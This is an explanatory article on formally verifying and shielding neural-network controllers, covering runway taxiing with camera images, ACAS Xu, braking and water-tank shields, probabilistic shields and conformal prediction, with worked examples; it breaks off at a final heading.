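# Formal verification and run-time shielding of controllers that learn to see, and what these methods require of latent states

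## What verifiers and shields need to know about a controller that sees

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. For example, it might set an aircraft's steering based on how far the aircraft has drifted, or apply the brakes based on the distance to an obstacle. Many controllers for aircraft, cars, drones and robot arms are now neural networks that take camera images as input. Tests can expose failures in such a network, but they cannot rule out failures that no test triggered. Formal verification and shielding aim for stronger assurance. Formal verification proves, before the machine runs, that a controller keeps it out of unsafe states. A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, works while the machine runs and allows only actions that pass its safety check in the current state.

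Researchers developed formal verification and shielding for machines whose state can be described by a few known numbers, such as position, heading and speed. The unsafe states form a region in the space of those numbers, and equations of motion predict how the numbers change. A controller with a camera receives pixels, which its network turns into a vector of unlabelled numbers. How much a proof or a shield can still establish about the physical machine depends on how that vector relates to position, heading and speed.

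### The control loop on a runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan down the middle of a runway at 5 metres per second. A flight simulator supplies the network's input images, which show the view from a camera on the right wing. Each cycle of the control loop has six steps.

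| Link | What it is | On the runway |
|---|---|---|
| State | The physical quantities that determine what can happen next | Crosstrack position p (metres from the centreline) and heading error θ (angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline) |
| Observation | What the sensors deliver | A greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels |
| Encoder | The network that compresses an observation | A neural network that reads the 128 pixel values |
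| Latent state | The vector of numbers that the encoder puts out | Two numbers, estimates of p and θ |
| Action | The command to the machine | A steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with the estimates in place of p and θ |
| Next state | The result of the dynamics, the rule by which the state changes under an action | p + vΔt sin θ and θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ |

In the last row, v is the taxi speed, Δt is the time step, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres. An aircraft that points 3 degrees away from the centreline moves about 26 centimetres sideways in a second, and the steering rule turns it back more sharply when the estimated error is larger.

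The latent state in this example is unusually easy to interpret because the designers trained the network to output p and θ, so each number has a name and a unit. An encoder that learns only to compress images produces a vector of unnamed numbers, which causes most of the difficulty in verification and shielding.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the whole loop as one equation:

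s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

The camera P turns the state into an image, the controller C turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f turn the state and action into the next state. Checking the network alone is not enough, because each action affects the next image. If the network misjudges the aircraft's position, it steers at the wrong angle, which takes the aircraft to a different place, where the network may misjudge the next image too.

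The equation is a simplification, because a single state can produce many images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore gives the sensor a second input for anything that changes the image but isn't part of the state. In a driving scene, this input represents lighting and weather. On the runway, it includes the distance the aircraft has already covered, which changes how the centreline dashes appear in the image.

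### What a verifier takes in and gives back

A verifier for such a loop takes in a set of starting states, the dynamics, the controller and a safety property, which is a precise statement that the machine never reaches certain states, or reaches them with at most a given probability. For the taxiing aircraft, the starting states might be all positions within 10 metres of the centreline with heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The safety property is that p stays between −10 and 10, because the runway ends there. Many verifiers also require a time horizon, such as the next 16 seconds.

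*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, describes the two answers we hope to get from a verifier: a proof that no run from the starting states enters the unsafe region, or a counterexample, which is a concrete run that does. Often the verifier gives neither, partly because, for all but the simplest systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

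Simulation takes less computation than formal verification and is often good at finding counterexamples, but it cannot prove that none exist. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

Verifiers therefore compute with sets of states. The reachable set consists of all states the system can get to from the given starting states. It can rarely be computed exactly, so verifiers use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, and the proof is valid. A method is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe.

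An over-approximation cannot prove danger in the same way. Each runway state can be plotted as a point, with position on the horizontal axis and heading on the vertical. Suppose that after some seconds the aircraft's state can lie anywhere on a thin slanted line. At one end, the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline and points 3 degrees outward. At the other, it is 9.9 metres out and points 3 degrees back in, because the steering has already begun to correct. A verifier that stores sets as upright rectangles uses the smallest one that contains this line. That rectangle has a corner at 9.9 metres and 3 degrees outward, a state the aircraft cannot be in at that time.

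One second later that corner is at 10.16 metres, off the runway, while every state that began on the line is at 9.64 metres or less. The verifier cannot decide whether the aircraft is safe, because it cannot distinguish the spurious corner from a real state. If the line had ended at 9.5 metres, the corner would have moved only to 9.76 metres, and the verifier could have correctly reported "safe" for every real state in the rectangle.

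Treating undecided states as dangerous can be badly wrong, as a benchmark in which a car must brake for an obstacle shows. The benchmark divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. The best earlier verifier had proved 2,669 of them safe, found counterexamples in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues ran a tighter analysis on the same system, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, and decided every cell. Of the 3,868 previously undecided cells, 3,867 were safe.

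Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cells that stay open. In a loose cell, all starting states share one verdict, but the over-approximation is too wide to show it. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so the verifier must split it, however precise its sets are.

### One action at a time

A verifier must check all starting states before the machine moves, whereas a shield checks only one action in one state at each step. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two arrangements. In post-shielding, the controller proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. In pre-shielding, the shield first supplies a list of safe actions, and the controller picks from it. Either way, the controller can remain a black box. The shield depends on a model of the environment and a safety property. Engineers use these to work out which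 actions are safe in each state, reasoning backward from the unsafe states.

That model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. In the review's example, a drone flies over a grid in a southwest wind. If it heads north from a certain square, it reaches the next square north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into the square to the northeast, where a building stands.

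In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built such a model for a simulated taxiway. It has 15 states, one for each combination of five bands of crosstrack error and three of heading error. The actions are left, right and straight on, and "straight on" carries a small chance that the vehicle veers off. They passed the model to PRISM, a model checker, which is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a stated property, or the probability that it does. For instance, PRISM can compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps if the controller makes the worst permitted choice every time.

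A shield's guarantee may be absolute or probabilistic, depending on the model. If the model allows the wind to always blow in the worst direction, an action counts as safe only if it is safe however the wind blows. If the model assigns probabilities to the wind, an action counts as safe if its risk stays below a threshold.

Verifying a controller that uses a camera starts from states and requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each of them. Shielding requires the inverse, which is knowing which states could have produced a given image.

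### Why pixels cannot stand in for the state

Without a state, the safety property and the verifier's inputs would have to be defined on images, which is much harder. On the runway, 128 numbers would replace two. "Off the runway" is a short inequality in p, but the corresponding set of images has no short description. Neither does the set of inputs that the verifier should consider. Katz and colleagues point out that one would have to define all images in pixel space "that look like a runway". The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of formal specifications among the main reasons why perception networks are hard to verify, along with their size and their sensitivity to slight changes in the surroundings.

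One property that is easy to state in pixels is that small changes to a given image's pixels should not change the output much. Much of the work on verifying image networks addresses this property. Katz and colleagues object that it covers only noise, not the variation in real camera images, such as different lighting or skid marks on the tarmac.

The motion of the taxiing aircraft can be written in one line, but Geng and colleagues stress that no interpretable equation maps a physical state to a pixel image. The camera term P in the loop equation therefore has no formula, and without one a verifier cannot propagate a set of states through it.

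The number of pixels is a further obstacle, because many verifiers divide the input space into cells and analyse each one. Katz and colleagues divided each of the two runway dimensions into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing the range of each of the 128 pixels in the 8 × 16 image into a dark half and a light half would give 2^128 cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The camera frames of Scarbro and colleagues are much larger, with 240 × 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 numbers each.

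Some verifiers propagate a single set of states forward in time instead of using cells. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, these methods can handle over a billion variables when the dynamics are linear, but only tens when they are nonlinear.

A still image may also lack part of the state, such as speed. In the braking benchmark, the controller receives the car's speed as a separate number alongside the 32 × 32 frame.

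### Why a latent vector does not repair this by itself

An encoder shrinks thousands of pixels to a vector that may be short enough for a verifier, so it is tempting to do the verification there. That requires a world model: an encoder together with a learned rule that predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, write it as a chain of three functions, leaving the action implicit:

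x(t+1) = dec(dyn(enc(x(t))))

The encoder enc compresses the image x(t), the latent dynamics dyn move the latent state one step forward, and a decoder dec turns the result back into a predicted image. Training shrinks the difference between predicted and actual images. An early version from 2018 joined an image-compressing network to a recurrent network that made the predictions. Later systems such as Dreamer improved their controllers on imagined sequences of latent states, which spares the machine a great deal of trial and error in the real world. (Some researchers, Geng and colleagues among them, also use the term for a network that draws an image from a given state. Such a network runs in the opposite direction and has no encoder.)

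In principle, a world model supplies every input a verifier needs except the safety property, which is hard to state because the coordinates of the latent vector have no names. Training does not assign crosstrack position to a particular coordinate. Peper and colleagues attribute this to how neural networks store information, with each feature spread over several coordinates and each coordinate holding parts of several features. Suppose a verifier proves that the latent state of the taxiing aircraft stays inside a certain box for 16 seconds. Without a map from latent vectors to p, nobody can tell which runway positions the box contains, or draw the runway's edge in the latent space to define the unsafe region. Akinwande and colleagues raise the same objection about environmental conditions, because a guarantee over a set of latent vectors does not specify which conditions it covers.

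The learned dynamics are a separate weakness. The rule p + vΔt sin θ comes from geometry and is as accurate at the runway's edge as in the middle. A latent rule is fitted to recorded image sequences, and it is likely to be least accurate where recordings are scarce, which usually includes the moments before an accident. A sound verifier's proof applies to the aircraft only if the proof's assumptions hold, and one of them is that the aircraft follows the latent rule.

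An interpretable latent state narrows the gap because it comes with a known map to named physical or logical quantities and a stated error for that map. The runway network's two outputs correspond to named quantities but still need a stated error.

### Conformal prediction: a stated error for a black box

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to turn a predictor's output into a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It treats the predictor as a black box, so it works for any encoder whose output one can compare with a true value.

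Take the network that estimates crosstrack position, along with 99 images that played no part in its training and whose true positions are on record. For each image, compute the distance in metres between the estimate and the truth. Sort the 99 distances. To tolerate an error rate α of 5%, pick the one at rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95, and suppose that it is 0.6 metres. For each new image the method then returns all positions within 0.6 metres of the network's estimate. If the estimate is 8.9 metres, the set runs from 8.3 to 9.5, and a shield can insist on an action that is safe for every position in that range. The guarantee is

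P(truth in set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof works by counting. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the calibration errors. It therefore falls in the first 95 of the 100 possible places at least 95% of the time.

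*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives (1 − α)/α as the minimum number of calibration examples needed for a useful prediction set, where α is the error rate. An error rate of 5% requires 19 examples, and one in a thousand requires 999. The survey also reports a test of the guarantee on a simulated robot with noisy sensors. With a target of 95% and 500 repetitions, the set contained the truth in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases for 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration examples, respectively.

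The probability in the formula is an average over all draws of calibration and test data, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls marginal coverage. Sets with 95% coverage may therefore almost never miss in the middle of the runway but miss often near the edge, where a miss matters most. The formula also applies to only one image at a time. If an aircraft takes 100 images on a run, all 100 sets will be right with at least 95% probability if α is lowered to 0.0005, because the error rates then add up to 5%. This requires at least 1,999 calibration images and makes the sets wider.

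The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that calibration data resemble future data. More precisely, the calibration and test examples must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) presents a case in which the data drift over time and coverage drops far below its 90% target for a substantial stretch. Moving from a simulator to a real machine can also break the assumption, as Lindemann and colleagues note.

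The assumption that calibration data match the data seen in operation can fail even in unchanged surroundings, because the controller's actions affect which states the camera sees next. Scarbro and colleagues had this problem when they calibrated their shield on data from an unshielded vehicle, since the shield changes the actions and therefore the mix of states and images. They suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would secure the guarantee they wanted at each step.

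## Collision avoidance and braking when the state is given

Some controllers receive distance, heading and speed as numbers instead of images, because other instruments measure them. Verification and shielding work best for these controllers. The remaining difficulties come mostly from the size of the network or the model, and from what the chosen safety property does not cover.

### The ACAS Xu networks

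ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to advise whether its own aircraft should turn. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. An array of neural networks trained to replace the table needs less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought proofs for the networks instead.

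Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further quantities determine which network is in use. The developers chose nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory has five, so there are 45 networks. Each contains 300 ReLU cells in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second.

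One of the ten main properties the team checked concerns an intruder approaching from straight ahead. The network must never output "clear of conflict" if the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead on a nearly opposite heading, and the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. Another property concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the last advisory was "weak left", the network must repeat it or output "clear of conflict". Both properties take only a few inequalities to write down, because every input is a named physical quantity.

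### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

To check a property, Reluplex searches for an input that lies in the given ranges and violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds.

The ReLU cells make this search hard. A ReLU cell computes max(0, x), so it passes a positive number on unchanged (the cell is active) and turns a negative one into 0 (the cell is inactive). Once every cell is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can do the search for that combination. But 300 cells have 2^300 combinations of active and inactive cells, or about 2 × 10^90.

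A network with two cells shows why a solver can skip most combinations of active and inactive cells. Let the cells compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), let the output y be their sum, and suppose that we want to prove y ≤ 1 for all x between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an x in this range with y > 1. If the first cell is active, x is at least 0, so the second cell outputs 0 and y = x. If the first cell is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1. The solver checks two cases instead of four because fixing the first cell also fixes the second. If x ranged only from 0.2 to 1, the solver would need only the first case, because x would always be positive.

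Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as it can. It lets some cells temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits on a cell only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every cell's input. In practice, splitting on about 10% of the cells often fixed all the others. However, the worst cases are still slow because the problem is NP-complete, and running times vary widely.

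| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
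| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The team also tested the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the team judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

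Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed. The team monitored the accumulated rounding error but says this does not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

A more basic limitation is that these properties describe single outputs of a network, not a whole flight. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass or collide within 0.93 seconds. Even a strong turn in that time changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. Proving that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in this case therefore doesn't show that the aircraft miss each other. That would take a proof about the whole control loop, including the dynamics, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues left to future work. Their proofs also don't establish that the five numbers that reach the network are correct.

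Checking a network of this size was a research result in 2017. On eight simple test questions about two of the networks, the best general-purpose solver answered three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Network verification now has an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. That year's competition used standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, and teams had to choose their tool settings before the final test sets became public. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The ACAS Xu networks now also appear in tutorials, such as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP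 Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which is step 6 in a series of worked examples for a commercial toolbox.

### A braking shield worked out by hand

A shield needs the dynamics from the start, because it allows or blocks an action based on what can follow from it. Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Every 0.5 seconds, the controller chooses between "continue" at the same speed and "brake" at full force. The shield has to determine when "continue" is still safe.

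- Stopping distance: v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres
- Distance covered in one more period at the same speed: vT = 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres
- "Continue" is permitted if the obstacle is at least 10 + 5 = 15 metres away

From exactly 15 metres away, the car can continue for one more period, start braking at 10 metres and stop just at the obstacle. From 14 metres, one more period leaves 9 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second despite full braking. The shield therefore has to brake at 14 metres, almost two seconds before the crash would otherwise happen.

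The rule depends on two state variables (distance and speed) and two properties of the dynamics (maximum deceleration and control period). An error in any of these can make the rule unsafe. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 12.5 metres and the threshold to 17.5, so a shield that uses the dry-road deceleration would allow "continue" for too long. The example also assumes an exact distance, which a camera cannot provide.

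### Computing a shield by solving a game

Engineers cannot work out such thresholds by hand for larger systems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automated the calculation for reinforcement learning, in which a controller, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent tries bad actions as well as good ones while exploring, so it needs protection from the first step.

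The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent should learn to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. The shield can ignore the heating and is built in four steps.

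1. **Abstract model.** The engineers choose labels, which are yes-or-no facts about the state that the safety property mentions. Here they are "level below 1 litre", "level from 1 to 99 litres" and "level above 99 litres". The engineers then write down a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, that describes how the level can change when the valve is open or closed. The automaton must over-approximate what the real tank can do.
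2. **Safety automaton.** A program translates the safety property into a second automaton. This one keeps track of how long the valve has had its present setting, and it moves to an error state as soon as a run violates the property.
3. **Two-player game.** The two automata together form a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each turn, the environment picks the next label and the agent answers with an action. An algorithm strikes out the error state, then every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to avoid a struck-out state, and so on until nothing changes. The states that remain are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.
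4. **Permitted actions.** In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead to another state in the winning region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can raise the level from 93 to 99 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with a closed valve can lower the level by 3 litres. These thresholds follow from the game rather than being programmed by hand, just as the 15 metres followed from the braking distance.

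Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstract model could then cause a violation. Both results depend on the model. If the real tank does something the model excludes, the agent wins the game by definition, and the shield permits every action from then on.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, which the simulation calculated from the car's exact coordinates. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without it, which was still crashing at the end of training.

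In an experiment with the video game *Seaquest*, the agent steered a submarine and received only images of the screen. A shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without divers on board while it still had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of these rules without lowering the agent's scores. But it took the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state instead of the images, and a real submarine with only a camera would have no such source.

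### Shields that allow a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible move of the environment may leave the agent with no permitted action. This might happen in *Pac-Man*, for example, if the player had to be safe even from ghosts that always make the worst possible move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) therefore model the environment as an MDP, with a probability for each move of the ghosts. They estimate these probabilities by observing the ghosts in small mazes and counting how often they move in each direction, given the player's approximate position.

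A model checker then computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after it if all later choices are as safe as possible. In the 2018 version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the shield permits action a in a given state if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 all of them do. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a risk of 1%, the shield permits risks of up to 2%.

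The rule always permits at least one action, but it sets no absolute limit on risk. If the safest action carries a risk of 40%, the same shield permits an action with a risk of 80%. Each action's risk is calculated on the assumption that later choices are safe, so an agent that keeps picking the riskiest permitted action can face much greater danger than any single figure suggests. Jansen and colleagues discuss a stricter alternative that puts a fixed ceiling on the risk under the worst later choices, but this can leave some states with no permitted action.

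For *Pac-Man*, the model consists of the exact positions of the player and all ghosts, and whose turn it is. It leaves out which dots the player has eaten because they don't affect safety. This shrinks a typical model from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The shield looks ten steps ahead. The results below are from 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
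|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, the danger is that they surround the player, which takes more than ten steps. The shield still raised the average score in these mazes, but it could not keep the player alive long enough to win many games. A shield for the braking car would have the same problem if its horizon were too short. At 14 metres, "continue" leads to a crash after 1.9 seconds, so a shield with a horizon of only three periods (1.5 seconds) would permit it.

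### Learning the probabilities from data

The probabilities in such a model are estimates, and a shield that uses them as exact values can miscalculate the risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval calculated from samples. If a certain transition never occurs in 100 tries of an action in the same state, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 20,000 tries without it, the interval runs from 0 to 0.018%. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval has to be wider. The shield uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

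It also keeps a risk budget. The agent starts with the total risk the user accepts, for example 5%, and at each step allocates the remaining budget across the possible next states. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, and the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst-case probabilities. The team proves that an agent following these rules stays within the accepted total if the true probabilities lie in the intervals.

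The tests covered media streaming, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met their safety targets, while a shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed them when samples were few. The robust shields were also more cautious, which lowered rewards when samples were few. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the target. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to measure risks of about 1%, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof.

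*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds the shield around a second controller, the backup policy, which is trained only to avoid violations. The shield allows the agent's action if the risk is small enough when the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The braking rule has the same form, with full braking as the backup. If the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to no more than ε, and the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states, the total risk stays within ε.

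The method has three modes. The exact mode requires all transition probabilities and guarantees safety from the first step of training. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities by counting, and its guarantee begins only when the agent has visited every pair of state and action often enough. The number of visits that the theorem proves sufficient grows with (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerated error and |S| is the number of states. For ten steps, an error of 0.01 and 1,000 states, that product is a billion visits to each pair, although far fewer may be enough in practice. The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged. In both of these learning modes, the agent can still cause accidents while it gathers data.

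In four test environments, RECREG's exact mode earned higher rewards than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also requires known probabilities. Each method fell slightly short of its safety target in one environment. RECREG reached 95.1% instead of 96%, and ProbShield reached 98.5% instead of 99%. These shortfalls are about what chance would explain.

Both 2026 methods can work without known probabilities, but they still assume much about the state and need a safety property written as an automaton.

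| Taken as given | Robust Shielding | RECREG |
|---|---|---|
| State at run time | The exact abstract state, from a finite set that groups together states alike in safety | The exact state, from a finite set |
| Labels | Known for every abstract state | Known for every state |
| Possible transitions | Either a list of those that can occur, or the smallest probability that any of them has | Nothing in the model-based and model-free modes |
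| Source of data | A simulator that can try every action in every state | Enough visits to every state and action during training |
| Start | A state from which the accepted risk is achievable | States from which the backup policy is safe enough |
| Time | No limit needed | A known number of steps within which any excessive risk shows up |

Robust Shielding needs the entry on transitions because its intervals never shrink to zero, so counting alone cannot rule out a transition. Goodall and Belardinelli justify their time limit with the example of a car that is already too close to stop and must hit the obstacle within a bounded time. In the braking example, five control periods are enough.

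Goodall and Belardinelli also tried RECREG on images, using the world model of DreamerV3. The shield uses the model to generate sequences of latent states, and an additional network output predicts whether each one violates the safety property. In *Seaquest*, one property required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent scored higher than those trained with competing methods and had a low rate of violations. But this version lacks the finite, exactly known state, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the world model predicts. Training still requires a signal at every step indicating whether the submarine has violated the property.

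## Aircraft taxiing verified on generated camera images

The ACAS Xu networks and the shield for the water tank get their state from an instrument or a simulator. The taxiing Cessna has only its wing camera, and a verifier cannot compute the images a camera would produce for a set of states. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the generator, to replace the camera. It maps a crosstrack position p, a heading error θ and two extra numbers to an image of 8 × 16 pixels that resembles the camera's view in that state.

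The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the team could join the two networks end to end. The joined network maps four numbers to estimates of p and θ, with the 128 pixels as a middle layer. Verification methods for controllers that receive their state as numbers therefore now apply.

The two extra numbers are latent variables, free inputs that stand for whatever changes the image while p and θ stay the same, such as the position of the centreline dashes. Unlike the latent state of a world model, they do not come from encoding an image. The verifier lets both take any value in a fixed range, independently at every step, and the proof must hold for all these values.

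### Training a stand-in for the camera

The training data came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 states at random, with positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and heading errors up to 30 degrees, and recorded the camera image for each. All the images show the same 200-metre stretch of one runway. The team cropped and shrank them to the controller's input format and adjusted their brightness so that every image had the same average.

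The generator learned from these images as one of the two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It draws an image for a given state. The second network, the discriminator, receives an image with its state and estimates the probability that the image is real. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

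The first generator had convolutional layers, which suit images but which most verifiers at the time could not handle. The team therefore trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU cells each, to copy it. This step is called distillation, and it minimised the average of

‖G_large(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − λD(G_small(z, s), s)

over random states s and latent values z. The first term adds up the pixel differences between the two generators' images. The second is a small bonus (λ = 0.007) for images that the discriminator D takes for real.

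The team also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it then generated only images of the gap between two centreline dashes. This failure, called mode collapse, is common in GANs because a generator can fool the discriminator with a narrow range of images. A proof based on this generator could have been correct without covering any image that contains a dash.

Simulated runs from nine starting positions looked much the same on the distilled generator's images as on real simulator images. All stayed on the runway and ended near the centre.

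### From images to a graph of cells

For each of the grid's 16,384 state cells, which spans about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can command over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. It first bounds the angle for the whole cell, then repeatedly splits the inputs into smaller pieces and bounds each piece until the result is within 0.0001 of the true minimum or maximum.

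The two steering angles then go into the equations of motion. Sine and tangent both increase over the range in question, so the upper limits for the next state are

p_next ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max

θ_next ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max

and the lower limits follow in the same way from the minimum values. Suppose that a cell covers positions from 5.00 to 5.17 metres and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, and that the steering angle there can lie anywhere between −5 and −2.5 degrees. After one second, the position is between 5.00 and 5.21 metres and the heading between −5 and about −2 degrees. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as a possible successor.

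After doing this for every cell, the verifier no longer needs the images or networks. It can use a graph with 16,384 nodes, one per cell, and arrows from each cell to its successors. Katz and colleagues searched this graph in two directions.

The backward search looks for starting states from which the aircraft might leave the runway. It assigns F(c) = 1 to every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline, and for all other cells it computes

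F(c) = max F(c′) over all successors c′ of c

A cell gets the value 1 if even one of its arrows leads to a cell with F = 1. Cells that keep the value 0 are proved safe, while cells with the value 1 are undecided, because some arrows exist only as a result of the over-approximation.

The forward search marks all cells that overlap the starting region, then their successors, and so on, one time step at a time. If the marked set stops changing, it is invariant, meaning the aircraft can never leave it.

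The backward search proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outward. Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably does leave the runway from these cells, because it has no time to turn.

The forward search started from all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and all headings within 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the reachable set had shrunk to a small region around the centre of the runway, where it stayed.

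The convergence result does not guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway while it converges. An aircraft that is 9.9 metres out and points 10 degrees outward drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second, so it crosses the edge after about 0.12 seconds, too soon for the steering to prevent it. This state is in the starting region of the forward search, whose grid extends to 11 metres, but the backward search cannot prove it safe.

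### Testing the generator's range

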